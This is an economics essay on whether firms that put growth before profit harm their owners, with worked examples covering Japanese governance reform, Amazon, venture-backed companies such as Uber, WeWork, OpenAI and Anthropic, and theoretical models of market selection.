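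The exchange was worried about two ratios. Return on equity is profit divided by the owners' capital in the accounts. The price-to-book ratio is the market value of the shares divided by that same capital, and is similar to Marris's valuation ratio. In *Initiatives for Fourth Year of Management That Is Conscious of Cost* (2026), the exchange reported that the proportion of companies on the Prime Market, its top tier, worth less than their book value fell from 50 to 27 per cent between July 2022 and March 2026. The proportion with a return on equity below 8 per cent fell only from 47 to 43 per cent. Investors have thus raised their valuations far more widely than companies have raised their returns, perhaps because they expect further improvement or larger payouts.

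According to METI, dividends from listed companies rose from ¥8 trillion in 2013 to ¥25 trillion in 2024, and share buybacks from ¥3 trillion to ¥17 trillion. The companies' profits more than doubled over the same period, from ¥28 trillion to ¥61 trillion, but the amount they retained rose only from about ¥17 trillion to ¥19 trillion. The retention ratio therefore fell from roughly 60 to 30 per cent, whereas a growth-maximizing firm would raise it.

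Japanese companies' returns remain low by international standards. In a January 2026 briefing, *説明資料（成長投資ガイダンス（仮称）の策定に向けて）*, METI put the 2024 return on equity at 9.4 per cent in Japan, 11.1 in Europe and 20.9 in the United States. Japanese companies earned 5.9 per cent on sales, compared with 10.5 per cent for American ones. American companies also use more debt, which raises return on equity without making the business more profitable. In April 2026 the Tokyo Stock Exchange gave a forecast return on equity of 9.9 per cent for TOPIX, its broad share index.

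Companies found it easier to pay out cash than to change their businesses. In surveys cited by the exchange, 51 per cent of companies had increased shareholder returns, but only 28 per cent had reviewed their mix of businesses and how they allocate resources, which 73 per cent of investors saw as an issue. Giving up a business is especially hard for managers who have promised its staff a career. *Governance of Japanese and U.S. Boards Compared* describes American boards as more willing than Japanese ones to sell troubled businesses to owners who could run them better.

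The cross-shareholdings that once protected managers have shrunk, by Nomura's estimate, from about a third of the market's value around 1990 to about a tenth by the late 2010s. In 2024 the largest non-life insurers promised to sell all of theirs after pressure from the Financial Services Agency, the regulator. The exchange's *Update to the Request Concerning Management That is Conscious of Cost* (2026) gives the example of the shoemaker Asics, which also plans to sell all its cross-shareholdings and use the money for investment and payouts. It also quotes investors who complain that other companies hold such shares without checking whether they earn their cost of capital.

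### The 2026 code

The latest revision of the governance code, dated 21 July 2026, encourages growth again. In *The Revised Corporate Governance Code to Promote Growth Investments* (2026), the Financial Services Agency and the exchange say boards should set a path for growth, explain the investments it requires, and keep checking whether the company is using its cash and other assets well. They don't want boards to focus only on short-term payouts, and a company may still hold cash if it can justify the amount. Companies have until July 2027 to report on how they apply the new code.

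Politics contributed to the change. Jiji Press' *Japan Governance Code Aims to Spur Growth Investment* quotes Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's view that companies had focused too much on shareholders, and says the draft was apparently aimed at curbing excessive payouts. The final version is more balanced than that suggests, since it tells boards to weigh investment against payouts in light of profitability and the cost of capital.

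METI published guidance on growth investment in the same month. According to a summary by the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, 河谷's *【1分解説】成長投資ガイダンスとは？* (2026), it asks companies and investors to focus on economic profit, which is

economic profit = invested capital × (return on capital − cost of capital).

Suppose a company has capital of 100, earns 12 per cent on it, and pays 6 per cent for it. Its economic profit is 6. If it invests another 50 at a return of 8 per cent, its average return falls to 10.7 per cent, but its economic profit rises to 7. Managers who want the highest return on capital would reject the project, while managers who maximize value would accept it. If the project earned only 4 per cent, economic profit would fall to 5, and only growth-maximizing managers would go ahead.

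The reforms therefore encourage companies to grow more, but not at shareholders' expense. A board can present almost any expansion as a good investment, and shareholders may have to wait years to find out whether it was. But friendly companies now hold fewer of the votes, so shareholders who doubt the board's forecasts have a better chance of removing the directors than Pickens had at Koito.

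## Is growth before profit at Amazon and venture-backed companies a cost to owners?

Suppose a company spends 100 to win a customer who brings in a profit of 30 at the end of each year. If the owners require an annual return of 10 per cent and the customer stays for five years, those profits have a present value of about 114, so the owners gain. If the customer leaves after four years, the profits are worth only about 95 and the owners lose. The company reports a loss of 70 in the first year either way.

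A company's annual loss can keep growing even when every customer is worth more than it cost to win, so a growing loss does not show that growth is harming the owners. Suppose each customer costs 100 to win and brings in 30 a year for five years. If the company wins one customer in its first year, then two, four and eight, its annual loss rises from 70 to 350 by the fourth year. If it then stopped looking for new customers, it would earn 450 in the fifth year.

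Usually some customers leave every year. If the first year's profit is certain, a new customer is worth 30 divided by the sum of the required return and the share of customers who leave each year. The company breaks even if 20 per cent leave. A customer is worth 120 if 15 per cent leave and 86 if 25 per cent leave.

Managers who want a larger firm can also overspend on customers who do stay. Suppose spending 800 on advertising brings in ten customers and spending another 400 brings in three more, all of whom stay for five years. Each customer is worth 114 and costs 92 on average, so the advertising is profitable overall. But the last three cost 133 each, more than they are worth, so the owners would be better off without them.

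### Amazon's early years

Amazon explained its policy in its shareholder letter for 1997, the year the online bookseller went public, and the aims it gave were those of a value-maximizing firm. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that Amazon would put growth first for the time being because the business depended on scale. Given a choice between better-looking accounts and the present value of future cash flows, he wrote, "we'll take the cash flows." He also said the company would drop investments that did not earn acceptable returns.

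Managers who only wanted a bigger company could have written the same letter, so the figures on customers are better evidence. Returning customers placed over 46 per cent of orders in the last quarter of 1996 and over 58 per cent a year later, while the number of accounts grew from 180,000 to 1.51 million. That many new buyers would normally lower the share of repeat orders, so customers were evidently coming back. Bezos also owned about two-fifths of Amazon after it went public, so he would have borne much of the cost of wasteful growth.

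Amazon could expand on thin profits because customers paid at once and suppliers waited weeks for their money. Suppose a retailer buys goods costing 10 each day, sells them after 30 days and pays for them after 60. It always has 300 of its suppliers' money to use. If its sales double, it has 600, so growth brings in cash. It has to give the money back if its sales shrink.

In 2014 Amazon made an operating profit of $178 million on sales of $89 billion, a margin of 0.2 per cent. It paid no dividend in its first 28 years as a listed company, though it occasionally bought back shares. Keeping the money in the company serves the owners only if it earns more there than they could earn elsewhere.

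Putting growth before profit paid off for Amazon's long-term shareholders. Those who bought in 1997 and held until the end of 2024 earned about 33 per cent a year. But the shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001, and much of the later gain came from a business that nobody had planned in 1997.

### Cloud computing and the spending of 2026

That business was Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Andy Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, recalls in the company's letter for 2025 that AWS used so much cash that a senior colleague asked at a 2014 planning meeting why Amazon was in the business at all. Amazon (2026) reported these results for the third quarter of 2026.

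| Segment | Sales | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $112.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 7.7% |
| International | $43.1 billion | $1.6 billion | 3.7% |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 38.7% |

AWS now earns 63 per cent of Amazon's profit on 23 per cent of its sales. That success does not mean that the rest of Amazon's expansion was worthwhile. In 2022, after Amazon had built more warehouses than it needed, its two retail segments lost $10.6 billion, and the company made an operating profit of $12.2 billion only because AWS earned $22.8 billion. Both retail segments have since become profitable, so Amazon had probably just built some of the extra warehouses too early.

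Spending on artificial intelligence has raised the question again. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, up from $128 billion in 2025 (Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In the year to September 2026, Amazon invested about $42 billion more than its operations brought in.

Jassy defends the spending by saying that AWS has to pay for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Data centres last more than 30 years, and chips and servers last five or six. He adds that customers have already committed to a substantial part of the new capacity.

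Suppose servers cost 100, go into use a year later and then yield 30 at the end of each year. On the day Amazon pays for them, they are worth about 119 if they last six years, about 103 if they last five, and only 86 if better chips make them obsolete after four. In this example, which assumes that prices hold up, Jassy's figures leave a fairly small margin for error.

The customers' commitments help, but more than $100 billion of them come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which loses money. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, another large AI developer that buys its computing power, so some of the demand comes from companies that Amazon helps to finance. Jassy attributed the latest budget increase, from $200 billion to $220 billion, mainly to higher memory chip prices. Amazon is therefore paying more for much the same capacity, which lowers the return on its investment.

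### When the stock market rewards growth

Early on, Amazon concentrated on growth for four years, then on costs for almost two, before trying to balance them. In *Growth versus Margins*, Aghion and Stein (2008) attribute such shifts to what investors reward, using a model in which nobody wants size for its own sake.

A manager in the model divides her effort between raising sales and improving profit margins. Investors try to judge her ability from her results. They learn more from her results on the task she puts more effort into, just as we learn little about a pupil from her poor French if she has been studying Spanish. So if investors think she is pursuing growth, they react more strongly to sales than to margins. The manager cares about the current share price because she plans to sell some of her shares soon.

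Suppose a manager can add 80 to this year's profit by pursuing growth or 100 by improving margins. The owners would prefer margins. But if investors expect growth, each unit of missing sales lowers the company's market value by about 0.55, while each unit of unexpected margin raises it by only 0.10, using the values in Aghion and Stein's illustrations. Switching to margins would raise profit by 20 but lower market value by 34. If she cares equally about profit and market value, she keeps pursuing growth. If investors had expected her to improve margins, she would have done that instead.

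As a firm grows, it runs out of customers who have not yet bought, so a manager who ignored the share price would gradually shift her effort from growth to margins. A manager who cares about the share price stays with growth too long and then switches entirely to margins. She then neglects sales until so many customers are waiting that she has to switch back. In one of Aghion and Stein's illustrations, the best policy is to devote a steady 22 per cent of effort to growth, but managers who care about the share price alternate between devoting all their effort to it and devoting none. The more they care about the share price, the larger the swings.

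Aghion and Stein predict that companies will grow faster when share prices in their industry react more strongly to sales, especially if their managers care about the short-term price. They knew of no direct test of this. Amazon's history fits the model, since analysts focused on its growth until about the end of 1999 and paid more attention to costs afterwards. But the dot-com crash also made it harder to raise money, which would have forced Amazon to cut costs regardless of what analysts focused on. In the basic version of the model, the manager's choice has no effect on later profit, so it leaves out the main reason to put growth first, which is to win customers who stay.

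### Why venture investors push for expansion

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, usually for about ten years, and most of these investments lose money. The investment firm Correlation Ventures studied more than 21,000 American financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65 per cent returned less than the investors had put in, and only 4 per cent returned ten times as much or more.

Suppose a fund puts 5 into each of 20 companies. With a cautious plan, each company would return 10. If it expands as fast as it can, it has a 10 per cent chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns nothing. The cautious plans would bring the fund 200 in total, while fast expansion would bring it 400 on average. Nobody knows in advance which companies will succeed, so the fund pushes all of them to expand. A founder who has only one company may reasonably prefer the cautious plan.

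The fund's investors gain from the push for growth in this example, but they may not always, because the fund's managers typically receive a fifth of any profit and do not share the losses. Suppose a fund of 100 can choose between a safe plan that returns 120 and a growth plan that is equally likely to return 200 or 20. The growth plan returns only 110 on average, but it raises the managers' expected share of the profit from 4 to 10. The managers therefore have a reason to gamble on growth even when their investors would be better off without it.

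Fast expansion makes most sense where a large company has an advantage that a small one cannot copy. Economies of scale are one such advantage. If software costs 100 a year to develop and each user costs 2 to serve, a company with 50 users can break even at a price of 4, while a rival with 10 users has to charge 12. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, may be another. More drivers on a ride-hailing service mean shorter waits, which attract passengers, who attract more drivers. Once the wait falls to three minutes, though, more drivers add little. Drivers and passengers can also use a rival's app alongside the first.

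### Predatory growth

The third meaning of growth-seeking was expansion that drives out rivals so that the survivor can charge more. American courts are sceptical of claims that a company is doing this. Since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, a company that accuses a rival of predatory pricing has had to show that the rival charged less than its costs and was likely to recoup its losses later through higher prices.

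Lina Khan, then a law student, argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that this approach misses how online platforms compete. Investors had let Amazon forgo profit for years, so it could afford long periods of low prices. It could also recoup its losses in ways courts would overlook, by raising prices on other products or charging its suppliers more. Her examples include Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down a takeover approach, Amazon cut its nappy prices by up to 30 per cent, and Quidsi agreed to sell to Amazon in 2010. Khan proposed that courts presume predation when a dominant platform sells below cost, or that governments regulate such platforms like public utilities.

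The opening calculation applies here too. If a company loses 100 driving out a rival and then earns an extra 30 a year, it gains if the next rival takes five years to appear and loses if it takes four. Critics of Khan's argument think new rivals usually appear soon, since shoppers can easily go elsewhere. Amazon closed Quidsi in 2017, saying it had been unable to make the business profitable. Critics also fear that courts would mistake ordinary investment in new customers for predation and discourage price cuts. Amazon's large profits from cloud computing are not evidence that it recouped losses from retailing. If it has recouped them, the fees it charges independent sellers are a likelier source than the prices of goods it sells itself.

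If predation works, the owners gain at the expense of customers and rivals. Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argued in *Venture Predation* (2023) that early owners can profit even if predation fails. A fund might pay 10 for a tenth of a start-up that sells below cost. If later investors expect a monopoly and value the company at 1,000, the fund can sell its stake for 100. The later investors lose money if the monopoly never appears.

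This requires later investors to overpay, and they are often professionals who can read the accounts. If they overpaid regularly, they would learn to pay less. But a few large mistakes are enough to make some founders and early investors rich.

### Uber and WeWork

Wansley and Weinstein's examples include Uber, the ride-hailing company, and WeWork, which took long leases on offices and rented them out for short periods. Both expanded at a loss with billions of dollars from the Japanese investor SoftBank and others.

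| | Uber | WeWork |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2018 | $11.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Operating loss, 2018 | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Revenue, 2022 | $31.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Operating loss, 2022 | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2023 | First annual operating profit, $1.1 billion | Filed for bankruptcy in November |

Uber's operating losses from 2016 to 2022 totalled about $29 billion. To make up for them, owners who required a return of 10 per cent a year would have needed about $44 billion by the end of 2023. Uber's market value was then about $125 billion. This rough comparison ignores the money invested before 2016 and the shares Uber issued to buy other companies, but the losses seem to have been a good investment for the owners as a group.

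Uber's investors did not share the gains equally. The venture firm Benchmark invested about $12 million in 2011 and sold a small part of its stake for about $900 million in 2018. Investors who bought at Uber's public offering in 2019 had earned only about 7 per cent a year by the end of 2023. SoftBank's group did better because it had bought most of its shares from earlier investors in 2018 at about $33 each, below the offering price of $45. SoftBank, the most prominent late investor, was therefore not a victim of the kind that Wansley and Weinstein describe.

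WeWork had less to gain from size. It had to pay rent on the whole of each building it opened, so its costs rose nearly in step with its revenue. In 2019 it owed about $47 billion in future rent, while its customers had committed to pay it about $4 billion. Investors valued the company at $47 billion that January, but it abandoned its public offering in September after they studied its accounts, and the pandemic then emptied its offices.

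WeWork fits the theory of venture predation better than Uber does. Its founder, Adam Neumann, reportedly raised about $700 million by selling shares and borrowing against them before the planned public offering, while SoftBank lost more than $10 billion. The losses in the table would not have been enough to predict this, because Uber lost more money than WeWork in both years. But Uber's loss per dollar of revenue fell from 27 cents in 2018 to 6 cents in 2022, when WeWork was still losing about 50 cents.

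### OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest companies now putting growth before profit are AI developers. Anthropic's figures come mostly from the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Its 2024 and 2025 figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). Its figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from press reports of an investor presentation, and the operating loss comes from an unnamed source (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026).

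| | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.72 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.76 |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | $17 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.03 |

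Both companies have also reported much larger net losses, which are a poor measure of the cost of growth. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. It had raised money by promising investors future shares, and the cost of that promise rose with its valuation. About $30 billion of OpenAI's $39 billion net loss for 2025 had a similar cause, according to an unnamed source of the *Financial Times* (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026)).

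Revenue figures also need careful reading. A run rate projects recent revenue over a whole year. In October OpenAI put its run rate at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than the figure investors had heard a month earlier (Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026)).

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue while coming close to breaking even, so growth in this market does not fully explain OpenAI's losses. One difference is that OpenAI serves far more non-paying users. It has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, so more than a billion people use ChatGPT free. The cost of serving them is an investment if enough later subscribe or bring in advertising revenue, and OpenAI began showing advertisements only in February 2026.

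Most of the spending goes on developing new models. Suppose a developer spends 100 on a model in the first year. That model earns 200 in the second year, when the developer spends 300 on another. The second model earns 600 in the third year, when the developer spends 900 on a third. The developer's cash flow is −100, −100 and −300, although each finished model has earned twice its cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument of this kind in 2025. Its weak point is the last and largest model, because the developer would lose money on all three together if that model earned less than 500.

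An AI model earns money only while customers keep paying for it. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026). But two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many large ones have no long-term contract (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*). Anthropic's own obligations last much longer. Its named contracts for computing power add up to about $637 billion, more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate (Kahawatungu, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its total commitments at about $800 billion. WeWork had a similar mismatch between long obligations and short customer commitments, though Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster than WeWork's did.

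Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is about to run out of money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and another $11 billion later that year at $1.25 trillion (Sostav, *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, 2026). It used up about $3.7 billion in the first quarter and held more than $73 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, 2026). At that pace, its funds would last about five years. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still held $131 billion. The listing raised another $81.3 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

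That offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offering price on the first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Early investors have made large gains on paper, but people who bought at the offering price need years of further growth and much wider profit margins. As with Uber, later owners can do badly under the same growth policy that benefited the first ones.

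### Founder control

In Marris's theory, managers have to keep the share price high enough to avoid a takeover, but a founder with special voting shares does not. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta and has about 61 per cent of the votes. Meta's virtual-reality unit made operating losses of about $64 billion from 2020 to 2024. When a large shareholder publicly asked Zuckerberg in 2022 to spend less on the unit, he could ignore the request. He did cut costs elsewhere after the share price collapsed, perhaps because his own fortune was in the shares.

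*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangements with those of such companies. Seven of Anthropic's founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). Their voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the arrangement could make an unwanted takeover harder (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

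Anthropic's founders still have much more reason than Marris's managers to care about their company's value. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their combined holdings as about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 9 per cent of the company. If the company lost $1,000 of value, they would together lose about $94, compared with $3.25 for Jensen and Murphy's typical chief executive. But other shareholders would bear about nine-tenths of the cost if the founders expanded the company too far.

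Research on other companies gives some reason for concern. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in 2009 that the more insiders' voting power exceeded their share of ownership, the worse their companies' acquisitions were for shareholders and the less value capital spending added. Martijn Cremers and colleagues found that companies with special voting shares tended to be worth more than similar companies when they went public, but the advantage faded over the following years. This pattern fits Mueller's life-cycle version of Marris's theory.

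Anthropic differs from Meta because an independent trust elects most of its directors. Mowshowitz thinks the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which also slow down a hostile takeover (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

Founder control can also protect slow growth. Shareholders who want Anthropic to grow faster or more slowly do not have the votes to force it to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make new systems safe and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would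 slow down unless its rivals did too.

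## In theory, does market selection favour firms that seek growth?

Market selection is the process by which some firms survive and expand while others shrink or fail, whatever their managers intend. It applies even to founders whom no shareholder can remove, because they still have to pay their bills. Models give mixed support to economists' argument that market selection should eliminate firms that don't maximize profit. A firm that keeps more of its profit can outgrow and outlast a more profitable one, though its owners may end up poorer than the other firm's owners. The outcome depends heavily on how easily investors can move money between firms.

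### Alchian and Friedman

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that managers cannot know the outcomes of their decisions. Each option has a range of possible profits, so managers cannot choose by profit maximization alone when one option has a higher average profit but also a greater risk of loss. Competition nevertheless selects firms by their results. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon, only the travellers on that road are still moving. Someone who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing the travellers' motives.

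An economist can similarly predict that higher wages will lead an industry to use less labour relative to capital, even if no firm changes its workforce, because the firms that already use less labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving.

In Alchian's account, firms have to make a profit to survive, but they don't have to maximize it. They only need to do better than their actual rivals, however poor those rivals are, and they may do so by luck. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long life is weak evidence that its managers are skilled.

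Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* describes how other economists turned this cautious argument into a defence of standard theory. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that under active competition only firms that come close to maximum profit survive in the long run. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a firm whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximizing returns "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". Other firms lose resources and last only as long as outsiders supply more. Economists could therefore treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if no manager was trying to. If Friedman was right, managers who sacrifice profit for growth can last only where competition is weak.

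Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, supports Friedman with a model in which one new firm enters the market each period, picks its output at random and never changes it. A firm leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative. New firms push prices down until almost all the survivors have efficient technology and strong demand, and happen to produce their most profitable output. This result requires cheap entry and firms that are tiny compared with the market. Firms in the model never expand, so it cannot show what happens when one firm uses its profits to outgrow another.

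### Profits count only if firms reinvest them

Friedman argued that successful firms grow because profit gives them resources. Sidney Winter modelled this mechanism in 1964. In his model, firms set output and prices by fixed rules. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, and loss-making ones shrink, until all the survivors just break even.

Winter found that some of these survivors may not be maximizing profit in any general sense. Suppose two bakeries each bake 400 loaves a day, one because its owner has worked out that this is the most profitable number and the other out of habit. Both survive. If the price of flour rises, the first owner will adjust and the second may not, so selection has to start again. An economist who assumed that all survivors maximize profit would then mispredict the second bakery's response.

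In a 1982 book, Winter and Richard Nelson argued that the retained earnings of profit-maximizing firms grow fastest, so these firms come to dominate the market. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that this analysis holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. The argument also works only if firms reinvest similar shares of their profits, because a firm with a lower return on capital can still grow faster if it retains enough of its profit.

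Here are two firms that each start with capital of 100 and raise no outside finance.

| Firm | Return on capital | Share of profit paid out | Growth rate | Capital after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-paying firm | 12% | 60% | 4.8% | 652 |
| Reinvesting firm | 10% | 0% | 10% | 4,526 |

The less profitable firm ends up about seven times as large as the dividend-paying firm. It would grow faster as long as its return stayed above 4.8 per cent, so its managers could waste more than half of its profit and it would still end up larger.

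The calculation holds returns constant, which favours the reinvesting firm, because its return would probably fall as it outgrew its markets. But that return would have to fall a long way before the dividend-paying firm caught up.

### Selection of firms and selection of owners

The owners of the dividend-paying firm receive 7.2 per cent of its capital every year, and they can invest this money in other firms. If those firms earn 10 per cent and reinvest all of it, the owners will have about 6,020 of capital after 40 years, with only 652 of it in the original firm. The owners of the reinvesting firm will have 4,526. As in the example of Marris's model, the owners of the slower-growing firm end up richer, here with a third more capital.

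A profitable policy can also spread without any single firm becoming large. Suppose the owners use their dividends to start more firms that earn 12 per cent and pay out 60 per cent, and reinvest the dividends from those firms in the same way. Each firm grows by only 4.8 per cent a year, but their combined capital grows by 12 per cent and reaches about 9,300 after 40 years, twice the capital of the reinvesting firm. The reinvesting firm is still the largest in the market, so comparing firms by size alone would wrongly suggest that its less profitable policy had won.

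This reply to the growth argument depends on what the owners do with their dividends. To keep pace with the reinvesting firm, they would have to invest about 72 per cent of their dividends in firms as good as the original. If they spend most of the money instead, the profitable firms fall behind.

Owners of the reinvesting firm cannot shrink it by spending more. An owner who wants cash can sell shares, but the cash comes from the buyer, and the firm keeps its capital. Managers who pay no dividends therefore keep the firm growing even if its owners want to save little. Selection among firms can favour such managers even when the owners who grow richest are those who took dividends and invested them well.

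### Why a value-maximizing firm eventually fails

The firms discussed so far faced no risk of running out of money. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, added this risk and found, contrary to Friedman, that a profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail eventually, while firms with other policies may survive for ever.

They define profit as the expected present value of what the firm pays out, so their profit-maximizing firm is a value-maximizing firm in the sense used here. They rejected the present value of earnings as the measure because managers who maximized it would never pay anything out. Keeping all the money would make the firm last as long as possible, but the owners would get nothing.

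In the model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average. Each year's earnings add to its capital, or reduce it if the firm makes a loss, and payments to the owners reduce it further. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. In the simplest case, average earnings and their variance stay constant, and the firm pays out a fixed amount each year that is less than its average earnings. Then

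probability of failure = exp(−2 × (average earnings − payout) × starting capital ÷ variance).

Suppose a firm has average earnings of 10 a year with a variance of 100, so a typical year's earnings differ from the average by about 10. It pays out 8 a year and starts with capital of 50. The exponent is −2 × 2 × 50 ÷ 100 = −2, so the firm has a 14 per cent chance of ever failing. With starting capital of 100, the chance would be only 2 per cent. If the firm paid out its full average earnings of 10, it would be certain to fail however much capital it started with.

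The firm can last for ever because it keeps 2 a year on average, and good and bad years partly cancel out. After 25 years it has added 50 to its reserve on average, with a typical deviation of about 50. After 100 years it has added 200 on average, with a typical deviation of only 100. Most of the danger therefore comes in the early years.

A value-maximizing firm builds up a smaller reserve. Each unit of capital it keeps costs its owners a unit of dividends now, but protects the firm against losses and may also let it earn more. Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns, so each extra unit of capital brings a smaller benefit than the last. Beyond some critical level the owners would rather have the money, so the best policy is to pay out everything above that level and nothing below it.

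If the owners require a return of 10 per cent, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a critical level of about 28 in this example. A firm that starts with 50 should therefore pay out 22 at once and never hold more than 28 again. A few bad years in a row could then ruin it at any time. This is unlikely in any short period but certain to happen eventually. The table compares the two policies.

| Policy | Fails within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
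|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out 8 a year | 9% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Pay out everything above 28 | 16% | 30% | 52% | 100% |

The value-maximizing firm is certain to fail, but it lasts about 137 years on average. Dutta and Radner show that if firms of both kinds keep entering the market, value-maximizing firms eventually become a negligible fraction of the total. In the example, if ten value-maximizing firms and ten cautious firms entered every year, the cautious firms would make up only about 56 per cent of all firms after a century and 86 per cent after a thousand years, by which time tastes and technology would have changed many times.

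The value-maximizing policy is better for the owners even though the firm fails. Discounted at 10 per cent to the start, its payments are worth about 122 to them, while payments of 8 a year are worth about 77. The cautious firm survives partly by holding money that its owners never receive.

The result also concerns caution more than growth. Suppose the cautious firm's managers took on an expansion that raised average earnings from 10 to 11 but doubled the variance to 200. If they still paid out 8 a year, the chance of failure would rise from 14 to 22 per cent. Dutta and Radner note that managers who cared only about survival would pay out nothing and choose the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. Such managers want the security that Marris described, but they would turn down many projects that would make the firm larger.

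### Rescue, takeover and the supply of capital

Dutta and Radner's value-maximizing firm is certain to fail only because nobody rescues it. Its business is as good as ever when its capital reaches zero. In the example, investors who put in 28 would own a firm worth 100, so they would gain from a rescue unless legal fees and other costs exceeded 72. Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue may cost more than the last, and that investors will then eventually refuse. They add that shareholders who cannot observe a manager's actions may have good reason to dismiss him after heavy losses, even if he was only unlucky. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some sound firms to fail, but relying on them makes the claim of certain failure much less general.

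The basic model also leaves out takeovers. A large reserve protects a firm from bankruptcy but makes it attractive to a raider. Suppose the cautious firm has accumulated capital of 200. A raider who bought it could pay himself 172 immediately and still own a business worth 100. The shares are worth at most 80 to anyone who expects the current managers to stay and keep paying out 8 a year. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that the threat of takeover may restrain managers who accumulate too much. Their cautious firms therefore have the best prospects where raiders cannot get enough votes, as at Koito in Japan.

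Investors might also refuse to fund such a firm. Those who put 50 into the cautious firm receive payments worth 77, or about 1.55 per 1 invested. They will accept this if the best they can get elsewhere is 1.50, but not if they can get 2. The value-maximizing policy would give them about 2.44 per 1 invested. An entrepreneur with an unusually good business can therefore satisfy investors and still run the firm more cautiously than they would like.

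This freedom exists because good businesses are scarce. If rivals could copy the best business immediately and in unlimited numbers, entrepreneurs would have to offer investors everything it could yield. Dutta and Radner accept that Friedman's argument would then be correct, but they show that even a short delay in copying lets some entrepreneurs depart from value maximization.

### When owners are equally patient

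In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found that selection does favour profit maximizers, under different assumptions. Each firm in their basic model has a single owner, who decides how much of its revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. Firms cannot borrow or sell shares. A firm maximizes profit in this model if it gets the highest revenue it can from whatever its owner lets it spend on inputs, regardless of how much it pays out.

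Suppose one firm turns every 100 of spending into 112 of revenue, while another gets 110. If both owners reinvest 95 per cent of revenue, the first firm's capital grows by 6.4 per cent a year and the second's by 4.5. After 40 years the more profitable firm has about twice as much capital, and its rival's share keeps shrinking towards zero.

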